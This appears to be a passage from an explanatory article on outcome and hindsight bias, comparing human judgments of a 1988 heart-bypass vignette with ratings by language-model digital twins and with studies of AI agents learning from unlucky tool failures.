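Results affect punishment more than blame in other experiments too. *They should have known better* reports that the result only slightly affected how much people blamed a driver, but substantially affected how much they wanted to punish her. Nobes and colleagues (2023) found that people usually punished heavily only when someone had been negligent *and* the result was bad.

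There are reasons to punish according to harm even if the unlucky person is no more blameworthy. Baron and Hershey note that courts often can't find out what someone knew, and that the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent the person was. A rule that ties punishment to harm may also set a clearer precedent. But the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart asked why a criminal should get a lighter sentence because the intended harm happened not to occur. American law generally punishes murder more than attempted murder, but the Model Penal Code, an influential model for state laws, recommends equal punishment for some attempts and completed crimes.

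In a malpractice case the result must count, because a patient who came to no harm has little to be compensated for. But the court must also decide whether the physician was negligent, and under Hand's formula that depends on the risk at the time of the decision. A death can be evidence of negligence if it reveals something about the care, as in the surgeon example. If the court already knows the odds and everything the physician knew, the death helps it judge how much the family lost, but not whether the physician chose reasonably.

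### A judge who ignores the result

A person or a language model should rate the quality of the decision in the bypass vignette the same whether the patient lives or dies. A judge who does this has avoided outcome bias in that case but may not have understood the case, since someone who approves of every physician would also give equal ratings. A useful check would be to raise the stated risk of death from 8% to 40%, which should lower the rating.

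Ignoring the result is also wrong in some cases. A judge who hears that the surgeon in the invented example has lost a patient, and still puts the chance of carelessness at 50%, has ignored good evidence. A fair test of any judge, including a language model, therefore has to take account of the information the case gives about the odds.

Nor does ignoring the result tell a judge how much to approve of the operation. That depends on how bad the alternative was, and the vignette doesn't say how this patient weighed ten more years of pain against the risk of dying. In their second experiment, Baron and Hershey asked people to rate those ten years on a scale where death in surgery is 0 and a successful operation is 100. On that scale, the expected value of operating is:

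0.92 × 100 + 0.08 × 0 = 92

Operating is the better choice if the patient would rate the ten years below 92, and the worse choice if he would rate them higher. A judge who assumes a rating of 60 should approve of the operation, while one who assumes 95 should disapprove, even if the patient recovers. Other judges may object that the physician made the choice instead of the patient, and that objection is just as strong after a recovery as after a death.

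## How did language models judge the same operation?

In early 2025, Toubia and colleagues asked a large sample of Americans about the bypass operation, then asked a language model to answer as each of them. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and aimed for a sample that matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. The first of the survey's four waves drew 2,509 complete responses, and the 2,058 people who finished all four made up the final sample. They spent an average of nearly two and a half hours answering.

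The bypass question came in the first wave. Each respondent read one of two versions, in which the operation either succeeded or killed the patient. Respondents answered the same version again in the fourth wave, about four weeks later. Ratings ran from −3 to 3.

| Respondents | After success | After death | Gap | Favourability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 1.66 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| Wave 4 | 1.64 | 1.04 | 0.60 | 1.34 |

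The gap shrank in the fourth wave, mainly because ratings after a death rose a little, but it was still far too large to be due to chance. As in the earlier studies, people on average approved of the decision even when the patient died.

### Unequal odds

The two versions differed in the operation's risk as well as its result. The stated death rate was 8% in the version where the operation succeeds and 2% in the version where the patient dies. The second physician therefore took a much smaller risk for the same benefit, and anyone judging by what the physicians knew beforehand should rate that decision at least as highly as the first. On Baron and Hershey's 100-point scale, the expected value of operating rises from 92 in the first version to 98 in the second.

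The respondents gave the riskier decision the higher rating. This is stronger evidence of outcome bias than the same gap would be with equal odds, but it makes the size of the bias harder to work out:

gap = outcome effect − extra credit for the lower risk

If the lower risk raised the average rating by 0.3 points, for example, the outcome effect in wave 1 was 1.08 points. This may partly explain why the gap here was smaller than the 1.36 points in the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, who gave a risk of 8% in both versions.

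Toubia and colleagues also reworded the ends of the scale. In 1988, a rating of 3 implied that the opposite decision would be inexcusable. It now means "Clearly correct, an excellent decision", so it is easier for both people and models to give.

### The twins' ratings

The profile behind each twin was a long text that listed questions, their options and the respondent's answers. It covered 14 questions about the person's background, 279 about personality, 85 that tested reasoning and knowledge, and 34 about economic preferences. It left out all the classic experiments in the survey, including the bypass question. Toubia and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1-mini to stay consistent with the answers in the profile.

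None of the tests in the profile measures trust in doctors or experience of surgery, so the model had to predict each person's judgement of the physician from less directly related traits, such as how anxious or agreeable that person was.

All the twins rated the decision between "correct" and "clearly correct", and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions. Ratings of 1, 2 and 3 all mean that the decision was correct, so no twin rated it as wrong or evenly balanced. Some of the real respondents must have done so, because their average rating after a death was 0.88, which is below 1.

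The difference between the two groups of twins was close to zero. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the ratings that Toubia and colleagues released. They found a gap of 0.493 standard deviations for people and −0.017 for the twins, whose ratings were very slightly higher after a death. The human figure matches the gap in the fourth wave, while the gap in the first wave works out at about 0.60.

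With roughly a thousand twins in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the twins runs from about −0.10 to 0.07. The ratings all lie between 1 and 3, so their standard deviation can't be much above 1, and the real gap is unlikely to be more than about a tenth of a point in either direction. That precision applies only to one model answering one question under one set of instructions.

Because the odds were unequal, even a gap of zero is ambiguous. The result and the risk may have had no effect on GPT-4.1-mini's ratings. Or the lower risk may have raised its rating by about as much as the death lowered it, in which case its ratings did contain an outcome bias, though a smaller one than people's. Testing two further versions, a success at 2% and a death at 8%, would show whether the risk and the result each affect the model's ratings.

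The twins shared some human biases. They reproduced 6 of the 10 between-subjects effects that Toubia and colleagues had found in both rounds of human answers. One of these was the framing effect, in which people become more willing to gamble when a choice is described in terms of deaths instead of lives saved. Wang and colleagues report that this effect was larger among the twins (0.94 standard deviations) than among the respondents (0.76). So the missing outcome effect can't be explained simply by the model reasoning correctly about everything.

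Toubia and colleagues noticed that the twins were also more willing than people to accept a risky vaccine in another question. They suggested that future research examine whether twins are "systematically more trusting of the medical profession than humans". Their experiment could not have tested this, because the physician was the only decision-maker in the outcome-bias question. Unlike the 1988 study and its replication, the survey had no version in which the patient chose the operation. It also had none in which a pilot or an investor took a comparable risk. The twins might have approved just as much of anyone who accepted a small risk for a large benefit.

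### Six other models

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave the same profiles and questions to six more models: three DeepSeek models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max, Google's Gemma-4-31B-it and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The table compares their ratings with those of the wave 1 respondents. The last column gives the standard deviation within each group, estimated from the published test statistics by assuming two groups of equal size.

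| Judge | After success (8% risk) | After death (2% risk) | Gap | Favourability | Standard deviation (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1.66 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.27 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 1.93 | 1.14 | 0.79 | 1.54 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.01 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.49 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 2.03 | 0.51 | 1.52 | 1.27 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 2.00 | 1.28 | 0.72 | 1.64 | 0.4 |
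| gpt-oss-120b | 1.79 | 1.83 | −0.04 | 1.81 | 0.4 |

Gemma is missing because its ratings did not vary, which made a statistical test impossible. Zhang and Ma counted Gemma as failing to reproduce the human effect.

Four of the six models rated the physician lower when the patient died. The gap was about the same size as for people in DeepSeek V3-0324 and Qwen, and nearly twice as large in DeepSeek V4-Flash. These four models made the same mistake as the respondents, because the stated risk was lower in the version where the patient died. The finding that twins ignore the outcome therefore applies to GPT-4.1-mini, with some support from gpt-oss-120b and Gemma, but not to language models in general.

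The ratings from gpt-oss-120b were 0.04 points higher after a death, a difference that was just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). A judge who ignored the result and gave a little credit for the drop in risk from 8% to 2% would produce this pattern. But the difference reached significance only because there were so many twins and their answers were so alike, and it is so small that the model responded very little to the lower risk, if at all.

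The models rated the physician higher than people did more consistently than they ignored the result. When the operation succeeded, all five models in the table rated the physician above the human average. Over both versions, four of them did so, by between 0.2 and 0.5 points, and DeepSeek V4-Flash matched the human average exactly. Qwen and the two older DeepSeek models were influenced by the result and were still more generous than people, so an explanation for the generosity does not also have to explain indifference to the result.

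Both OpenAI models showed almost no gap, and all four models that showed a clear one came from Chinese companies. Differences in post-training could explain this split, but the models also differ in size, age and design, and seven models are too few to separate these causes. Within the DeepSeek family, the gap grew with each new version, from 0.79 to 1.04 to 1.52 points, so newer models do not necessarily show less outcome bias.

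Zhang and Ma ran all 16 classic experiments in the survey. Gemma reproduced 5 of the human effects, Qwen and gpt-oss-120b 6 each, the two older DeepSeek models 7 each, and DeepSeek V4-Flash 11. Most of these models therefore often failed to reproduce an effect. But DeepSeek V4-Flash, which behaved most like people overall, overshot the human result on the bypass question by a wide margin.

### Twins that answer alike

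People's ratings of the physician varied much more than those of most of the models. The standard deviation was about 1.3 points for the respondents but only about 0.4 for Qwen and gpt-oss-120b. Researchers call this compressed variance, and Zhang and Ma found it in many of their tests. The twins' answers tended towards the middle of the human range, so they were too high for people who gave low ratings and too low for people who gave high ones.

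Compression makes Cohen's *d* misleading in comparisons between people and models, so gaps in scale points are a better guide for this question. Qwen's gap of 0.72 points is slightly smaller than the human gap of 0.78, but its *d* is about 1.8, three times the human figure of 0.6, because Qwen's twins hardly differed from one another.

It could also explain part of the original result. In an invented example, ten people rate each version of the case, and most of them choose 2 whatever the outcome.

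| | Ten people's ratings | Average | Most common rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| After success | eight give 2, two give 1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| After death | six give 2, four give −1 | 0.8 | 2 |

A model that gives every twin the most common rating will answer 2 throughout. It will show no outcome effect, where the people show one of 1.0, and its favourability will be 2 instead of 1.3. These differences arise only because the model leaves out the minority who react strongly to a death, not because it especially trusts doctors or ignores results on principle.

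Human ratings may well have this shape, since they varied far more after a failure than after a success in the replication by Aiyer and colleagues. The five models in the table also fit the idea. DeepSeek V4-Flash, whose ratings varied about as much as people's, was exactly as favourable as they were, and the two models whose ratings varied least were the most favourable. But five models are few to base a pattern on, and the explanation could be the reverse, since a model that rates every physician highly will also give ratings that vary little.

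Better profiles might produce more twins who judge harshly, if the model could identify harsh judges from their other answers, but so far it can't. Wang and colleagues compared each GPT-4.1-mini twin with its own respondent, after removing the average difference between the two versions. The correlation was 0.025, where 1 would mean that the twins ranked people perfectly and 0 that they gave no information about who was harsher. In the tests by Zhang and Ma, no model's correlation on this question was above 0.08. The low correlations may partly reflect noise in the human answers, because a single rating is an imprecise measure of anyone's views and even a perfect twin could not predict the noise.

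Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether twins could reduce the number of people that a study needs. A twin's rating can sharpen an estimate of the human average only if it helps to predict that person's own rating. At best, it removes this share of the estimate's variance, which measures its uncertainty:

largest possible reduction = (correlation)²

For the bypass question this is 0.025², or about 0.06%. For 12 experiments from the survey, they also simulated recruiting only 90% of the planned participants, and the twins could not make up for the missing 10% in any of them.

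With correlations this low, the 2,058 twins are more like one judge answering the same question 2,058 times, after reading a different biography each time, than like 2,058 separate judges. The large sample shows very precisely how GPT-4.1-mini responds to this case, but gives little information about the variety of opinions the model was supposed to represent.

A high accuracy score doesn't rule out this problem. Toubia and colleagues scored each answer by its distance from the real one:

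accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ length of the scale)

The bypass scale spans 6 points, so a twin that answers 2 for someone who answered 1 scores 83% for accuracy. Across all the survey's tasks, the twins scored 71.7%, compared with 59.2% for random guesses and 81.7% for the respondents' own repeated answers.

Of the six models Zhang and Ma tested on the bypass question, Gemma was the most accurate, at 84.5%, although its ratings never varied. DeepSeek V4-Flash was the least accurate, at 78.1%, although it had the largest gap between the two versions and was the only model whose ratings varied as much as people's. An answer near the middle of the human ratings loses little accuracy when compared with any one person's rating, even if it misses the effect the experiment was designed to detect.

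Toubia and colleagues also tried other ways of building twins. They varied the format of the profile, replaced it with a summary, asked the model to reason before answering, used the larger GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, and trained GPT-4.1-mini further on 500 of the profiles. Overall accuracy stayed between 67.9% and 71.9%, but two sets of twins with the same overall accuracy could still respond quite differently to the patient's death.

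### Room on the scale

The gap can be at most twice the distance from a judge's favourability to the top of the scale, so a judge could show a gap as large as the respondents' 0.78 points unless its favourability was above 2.61.

The ceiling can't explain gpt-oss-120b's ratings, because its favourability of 1.81 leaves room for a gap of up to 2.38 points. It might explain GPT-4.1-mini's, depending on how many twins chose the top rating. If nearly all of them gave a 3, the scale could have hidden an outcome effect, but if most gave a 2, ratings had plenty of room to fall after a death. A range from "correct" to "clearly correct" is compatible with either case.

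The coarse scale could have hidden a smaller effect. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses among them. Toubia and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for their main analysis, which makes the model almost always choose the most probable answer. Suppose a twin assigns a probability of 80% to a 2 and 20% to a 1 after a success, but 55% and 45% after a death. The death has changed the probabilities, but the twin still answers 2 in both cases.

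This can't account for all the missing effects, because gpt-oss-120b and Gemma showed none even though Zhang and Ma left the temperature at each provider's usual setting. A finer scale, like Baron and Hershey's from −30 to 30, would be a better test, because a judge could lower a rating slightly without changing its label. Researchers could also record a model's probabilities where its provider makes them available.

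### One well-known case

All these results come from one question about one patient. The size of the outcome effect in people varies a great deal from case to case, and there is no reason to expect models to be more uniform. A model that shows no effect for a bypass operation might show a large one for a missed diagnosis, where the quality of the decision is more open to doubt. Tests with other cases have found models more swayed by outcomes than people are.

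The case is also famous, and psychologists have discussed it since 1988. The model was trained on a large part of the internet, which probably included the case and the lesson that the result should not count. Wang and colleagues note that they did not check whether the model's training data overlapped with the classic experiments, and that their analysis should not be read as a test of entirely new questions.

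Familiarity could push the ratings either way. A model may give the answer that the textbook recommends or, when asked to imitate an ordinary person, reproduce the bias that the textbook describes. In the same survey, the instruction to imitate a person did not stop GPT-4.1-mini from drawing on what it knew. Of its twins, 98.8% gave the correct number of African countries in the United Nations, 54, while real respondents' guesses varied widely.

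The newest models could also have learned the human pattern from the respondents' answers, which Toubia and colleagues published in 2025, before DeepSeek released V4-Flash. There is little sign that V4-Flash memorised them. Its correlation with individual respondents on the bypass question was only 0.009, and its average after a death, 0.51, was well below theirs.

To find out where such differences come from, Zhang and Ma propose replacing real facts in the questions with invented ones, telling the model to answer intuitively, or comparing versions of one model before and after post-training. For outcome bias, a simple start would be to write a new medical case about an unfamiliar operation and vary the result while keeping the stated risk the same.

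Asking the model for its own opinion would also help. Because it was told to imitate someone, a high rating could mean that it approves of the physician or only that it expects the person in the profile to approve. GPT-4.1-mini's prediction about people was wrong either way, but only its own approval is relevant to how it would respond to a patient or a hospital asking whether a surgeon had made a reasonable choice.

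Results from GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, also can't be assumed to hold for its successors. In a separate experiment on how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, Wang and colleagues compared it with the later GPT-5.4. The average distance between the model's group results and the human ones was 44.8 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 23.3 for GPT-5.4. That experiment did not involve physicians, but it suggests that a mismatch between GPT-4.1-mini and the public may not persist in later models.

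## Why do other tests find models swayed by results?

GPT-4.1-mini rated the physician about the same whether the heart patient lived or died, but the outcome of another medical case did affect the judgment of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, found that GPT-4 called a treatment inappropriate in 85% of its answers when the case ended badly and in none when it ended well.

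### GPT-4 in the role of a clinician

Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier wrote ten short medical cases, each meant to provoke a different cognitive bias. Every case had two versions with the same clinical facts. They told GPT-4 to answer as 500 invented clinicians, who differed in specialty, experience, gender and place of work. GPT-4 answered both versions of every case in free text as each clinician, according to a news article about the study, *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025).

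Wang and Redelmeier classed the 85% result as hindsight bias, but GPT-4 was judging the treatment, not how predictable the result had been, so the difference is an outcome effect. It is nearly twice the largest gap among the Dutch doctors, although the cases are too different for a close comparison. Wang and Redelmeier concluded more generally that a model's biases can be larger than those of practising clinicians.

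GPT-4 showed a strong bias in nine of the ten cases. The exception was a question about interpreting a screening test, where people often overlook how common the disease is. GPT-4 got the probability right about 94% of the time, whether the disease was common or rare. It could therefore handle stated probabilities well and still judge a treatment harshly because of how the case ended.

The invented clinicians' characteristics did not significantly affect GPT-4's bias. It was slightly more biased as a family physician and slightly less as a geriatrician, but it remained biased across all specialties and lengths of experience. As with the digital twins, the 500 respondents may be little more than one judge answering 500 times. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, a model from the same period, showed different biases, some of them in the opposite direction to people's. Both models are now several generations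 old, so the 85% figure is weak evidence about current ones.

### Legal responsibility and hindsight

Models from the same period also overreacted to results in a legal setting. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida and colleagues (2023) took eight studies first run on people and repeated them with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat. One measured how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) describes the effects as much larger in the models than in people.

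A larger effect in models than in people can mean either that the result changed the models' average answer more or that their answers varied less. Lower variation inflated Qwen's Cohen's *d* on the bypass question.

Hindsight effects in models also appear outside law and medicine. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, using invented decisions by managers. Each test paired two versions of a decision that differed only in the detail meant to trigger the bias. All 30 biases appeared in at least some of the models.

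Matsuura and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's clinical judgment changes when the model is given a patient's complete timeline, including later events. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, describes the changes they found as consistent with hindsight. But a complete timeline usually contains more than the final result, and some of the extra information may justify a different judgment.

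In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) measured how much a record written after a diagnosis can reveal about it. They described the same 1,053 emergency patients to four models in several ways and asked for a diagnosis. The models were right in 25.4% of cases when the description used mainly information available on arrival, and in 39.7% when it was a summary based on notes written after the diagnosis was known. That summary was supposed to cover only the period before the hospital visit.

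Deleting the names of diagnoses did not eliminate the gap. Other words still hinted at the diagnosis, such as "melena", which means black stools that suggest bleeding in the gut. A patient might have mentioned the black stools on arrival, or a doctor who already knew the diagnosis might have chosen to include them. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the influence of hindsight. In studies that use real records, a model may appear to have hindsight bias when it is using clues the writer left in the text.

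### Estimates from newer models

Jhang's experiment avoided this problem by using 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes, and changing only what the model learned about the outcome. In an invented example, a woman leaves home without an umbrella and then either gets wet or stays dry. Each request was a separate conversation, so the model could not repeat an earlier estimate.

In one condition, the model estimated how likely an outcome was without knowing what had happened. In another, Jhang revealed the outcome but told the model to set it aside and make a prediction from the situation alone. The difference between the two estimates measures hindsight:

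hindsight shift = estimate after learning the outcome − estimate without knowing it

People usually rate an outcome as more likely once they know it happened, as the Dutch doctors did. Jhang found that GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each run at a low and a high reasoning setting, rated an outcome as slightly *less* likely when they were told it had happened. For Gemini, the average drop was about 2 points on the low setting and 4 on the high one. The models may have overcorrected for being told the outcome. Jhang also mentions two other possible explanations, which are the wording of the question and the chance that these publicly available situations were in the models' training data.

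These newer models therefore did not make the error that seems to explain much of the outcome's influence on people's judgments of negligence. But the situations included no physician or other decision-maker to judge. A model could estimate the risk correctly and still judge a physician whose patient died more harshly, as many people did in the replication of the bypass study after correctly reporting the 8% risk.

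### Lessons from unlucky failures

Nakayashiki tested whether a chance result changes what an AI agent does next. AI agents are models that carry out tasks using software tools. Some write notes about past attempts and read them before the next one. If an agent treats bad luck as a mistake, its notes could lead it to abandon a good method.

The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting a shop's nightly sales records. For each task, an agent could choose between two tools that cost the same but differed in reliability. In one example, the better tool had worked in 202 of its last 240 runs (84%) and the worse one in 145 of 240 (60%). One more failure would barely change the better tool's record.

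Nakayashiki then wrote two versions of an account of a previous run, in which an agent checked these records and sensibly chose the better tool. The tool worked in one version and returned a temporary error in the other. A model read one version and wrote a lesson from it, using instructions from ReasoningBank, a published method for giving agents a memory. ReasoningBank has separate instructions for successes and failures, and those for failures include "reflect and think why the trajectory failed".

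Next, a fresh session of the same model chose a tool for a new run. It received both tools' records, the result of the previous run and one note. The note was the lesson written after the failure, the lesson written after the success, or an irrelevant fact about the task. Eleven models went through this procedure, and the whole study collected 90,084 answers.

After a failure of the better tool, models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases if they had read the lesson about that failure. With either the irrelevant note or the lesson from a success, they did so in only 0.4%. After a success, the rate was 0.1% with the matching lesson and 0.1% with the irrelevant note. Nakayashiki's main measure compares the influence of the result with and without a lesson:

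effect = (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points, or +0.112

The failure alone therefore had almost no influence on the choice. The lesson about the failure also had little influence alone. Models that read the lesson but were told the previous run had succeeded chose the worse tool in only 0.2% of cases. Models changed tools mainly when they had both a recent failure and a lesson drawn from it. However, the better tool's advantage was so large that a model could have lost some confidence in it and still chosen it.

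Not all of these choices were clear errors. In half the tasks, the record included a statement that failures were independent, so one failure did not help predict the next run. The effect was +0.042 in those tasks and +0.181 in the other half, where the record did not specify whether failures were independent. Without that information, a recent error might mean the tool was still broken, so trying the other one was more defensible. But even then, the lesson contained no new evidence, because the model could already see the record and the failure.

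Good luck had no comparable influence. When the agent in the account chose the worse tool and it happened to work, models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. The tools' records may have prevented a larger effect, since they showed that the other tool was better. The instructions may also have contributed to the difference between good and bad luck, because asking why a run failed implies that the agent did something wrong.

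The effect varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the conditions used to calculate the main measure. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of +0.047 and +0.031. The effect was clear in the other six models and reached +0.352 in Qwen 3.8 Max.

The lessons help explain some of these differences. In one, Claude Opus 5.5 described the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". In three lessons that changed a later choice, the model had recommended switching tools after an error *within* a run, but the fresh session applied this advice to the start of the next run. Some of the 11.6% may therefore come from misapplied advice rather than a belief that the original choice was poor.

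The models were not simply following any instruction in a note. In another condition, the note contained only an instruction to use the worse tool every time. Kimi K3 ignored it in all 1,024 answers, but chose the worse tool in 12.5% of cases after reading its own lesson about a failure.

### Telling models to disregard the result

A general warning about bias seems to reduce it only slightly. In *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases* (2025), Wang and Redelmeier added a sentence asking an OpenAI GPT model to keep cognitive biases and other pitfalls of reasoning in mind. The model's answers became 50% longer and mentioned cognitive biases more than 100 times as often. But overall bias across ten cases fell by only 6.9% and none of the biases disappeared, so a model's discussion of bias is poor evidence that it has avoided it.

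Jhang tested a more specific instruction, a request to set the outcome aside, by removing it. Without it, estimates rose by 3.93 points in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.85 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash on its high setting. The instruction reduced the influence of the outcome, but both changes were below the 5 points Jhang had chosen in advance as the smallest effect of interest. Gemini also had no hindsight bias for the instruction to correct, because its estimates were about 3 points too low even without it.

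Nakayashiki added a note to the lesson-writing instructions. It told the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound on that basis. A separate variant replaced ReasoningBank's two sets of instructions with a single neutral set for both successes and failures, and allowed the model to say that no change was needed. The table shows how often models chose the worse tool after an unlucky failure.

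| Model | Irrelevant note | Standard lesson | Lesson with decision-quality note | Lesson from neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 11 | 0.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0.0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
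| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |

The decision-quality note lowered the average by about a third, but its effect ranged from eliminating the problem in Gemini 3.8 Flash to doing nothing for Mistral Large 4. The neutral instructions had a larger average effect, but they changed two things at once. The improvement could come from no longer asking why the run failed or from adding the option to change nothing.

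Either remedy might also stop a model from learning when it should, because an agent that attributes every failure to chance would keep calling a broken tool. All the failures in the experiment were temporary, and the better tool always remained better, so Nakayashiki did not test whether a model with the same instructions would notice that a tool had really broken.

Another option is to withhold the result. People can't easily forget that a patient died, but a new session with a model contains no information about the death unless someone includes it. A hospital could ask a model to assess the decision from a description that stops before the operation. The findings of Zhu and colleagues suggest that someone should write this description before anyone knows the result, because a record written afterwards may still contain many clues even if its last line is deleted.

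### What could reconcile the findings

These studies differ in several ways at once, and the table sets out the main ones.

| Study | Models | Role given to the model | Question | Form of answer | Were the odds stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toubia and colleagues; Zhang and Ma | GPT-4.1-mini; six others | A particular survey respondent | How good was the decision to operate? | Rating from −3 to 3 | Yes, but 8% for the success and 2% for the death |
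| Wang and Redelmeier | GPT-4 | An invented clinician | Was the treatment appropriate? | Free text | Unclear |
| Jhang | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash | None | How likely was this outcome? | Percentage | No, the model had to estimate them |
| Nakayashiki | Eleven models from 2026 | An agent running routine tasks | Which tool will you use first? | Choice of two tools | Yes, as each tool's past record |

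The choice of model matters, because models given identical questions responded differently, both on the bypass question and in Nakayashiki's experiment. In both experiments, the OpenAI models were among the least affected by the result, while it clearly influenced the DeepSeek and Qwen models. Among Google's models, Gemma gave the physician the same rating every time, but the unlucky failures influenced Gemini 3.8 Flash.

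These studies don't show whether GPT-4 was swayed by results because it was an older model. OpenAI's later models seem less swayed, but they faced different tests. None of the studies gave GPT-4 the bypass question or gave a newer OpenAI model the case that GPT-4 judged so harshly. Age isn't a general explanation, since the gap on the bypass question grew with each new DeepSeek version.

The answer format could explain much of the contrast between 85% and zero. Suppose a bad result lowers a group's average opinion of a treatment from 1.0 to −0.4, and each judge calls the treatment inappropriate if their opinion is below 0. The next table assumes that opinions follow a bell curve. The average falls by the same amount in both rows, but the judges in the second row agree with one another much more.

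| Standard deviation of opinions | "Inappropriate" after a good result | "Inappropriate" after a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 27% | 60% |
| 0.4 | under 1% | 84% |

The same change in opinion produces a gap of 33 percentage points among judges who disagree widely and about 84 points among judges who think alike. A model playing 500 similar clinicians could therefore look far more biased than real doctors, even if the result changed the simulated clinicians' opinions no more than the real doctors'.

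A yes-or-no verdict can also hide an effect. Qwen 2.5 Max rated the bypass decision lower when the patient died, but its ratings varied so little that nearly all probably stayed above zero. If its twins had been asked only whether the decision was correct, they would have said yes almost every time in both versions.

Jhang's data are direct evidence that the form of the answer matters, at least for estimates of risk. When Gemini 3.8 Flash gave five weighted estimates instead of one, its hindsight shift on the high setting went from about 4 points below zero to half a point above. None of these studies includes a comparable test for ratings of a decision.

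Whether a case states the odds probably explains part of the disagreement too. If GPT-4's case didn't state the risk, a bad result was some evidence that the treatment had been a poor choice. In the earlier example of careful and careless surgeons, an unbiased judge who condemns any surgeon more likely than not to be careless would condemn none after a success and all after a death. The 85-point gap alone therefore can't show how much of GPT-4's reaction was a mistake.

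Nakayashiki's results support this explanation, since the effect was about four times as large where the record did not say that failures were independent. But the comparison used different sets of tasks, and some effect remained even where the record did say so. The DeepSeek and Qwen models also rated the physician lower after a death even when the risk was stated.

Asking a model to explain a failure may increase the failure's influence. In Nakayashiki's experiment, models given an irrelevant note almost always kept using the better tool after it failed, much as GPT-4.1-mini kept approving of the physician after the patient died. Models were much more likely to abandon the tool after reading a lesson that assumed something had gone wrong. The improvement with neutral instructions fits this explanation, but confirming it would require a study that changes only the request for an explanation.

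Whether the model's role affects its judgments is still a guess. Wang and Redelmeier varied the clinicians' specialty and experience, but they did not compare the clinician role with a layperson role or with a model answering as itself. A clinician might judge a colleague more strictly than a survey respondent would, or more leniently.

The wording of the question may also matter. People's judgments of punishment depend on the result much more than their judgments of negligence do, so a model's answers might also depend more on the result when the question is about legal responsibility than when it is about the quality of a decision. No model in these experiments answered both questions about the same case.

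One experiment could test several of these explanations together. Researchers could write a new medical case and vary the result, whether the text states the risk, whether the model answers as a clinician or a layperson, and whether it gives a rating or a yes-or-no verdict. They could then give all 16 versions to GPT-4.1-mini and to one of the models that reacted strongly to the patient's death.

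## Why might models rate the physician so favourably?

Four of the five models that Zhang and Ma could compare with the survey respondents approved of the physician more than people did, and so did GPT-4.1-mini, whether or not the patient's death affected their ratings. This may be partly because the twins' answers varied so little.

The models may also have a real tendency to approve of such decisions. The odds favoured the operation, and a model might be judging the decision by those odds. Or it might rate doctors highly, avoid blaming anyone, or give the kind of agreeable answer that its developers rewarded. Several of these could be true at once, because post-training could affect how a model weighs odds, views doctors and assigns blame.

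### The odds

In the 1988 case, the patient is 55 and can expect to live to 65 without the operation or to 70 with it. If a death in surgery counts as no further years of life, the figures that Baron and Hershey chose give:

expected years with the operation = 0.92 × 15 + 0.08 × 0 = 13.8

expected years without it = 10

The operation would also relieve his pain. Even counting only expected years of life, it is the better choice until the death rate reaches one in three. At that rate, a two-thirds chance of 15 more years averages out to the 10 he can expect without surgery. Someone who valued each year 10% less than the one before would still choose the operation, because it would be worth the equivalent of 7.3 years, compared with 6.5 without it.

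Toubia and colleagues kept these figures only in the version where the operation succeeds. The survey's online documentation gives the full wording on two pages, *Block: Outcome bias - success* and *Block: Outcome bias - failure*. In the failure version, the operation has a lower death rate and raises the man's life expectancy to 75 instead of 70.

| Version | Death rate | Expected years with the operation | Expected years without it | Gain |
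|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation succeeds | 8% | 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 | 10 | 3.8 |
| Patient dies | 2% | 0.98 × 20 = 19.6 | 10 | 9.6 |

The physician whose patient died had therefore made a much better choice, with a larger benefit and a lower risk. The respondents' outcome bias must be larger than the difference in death rates alone suggests.

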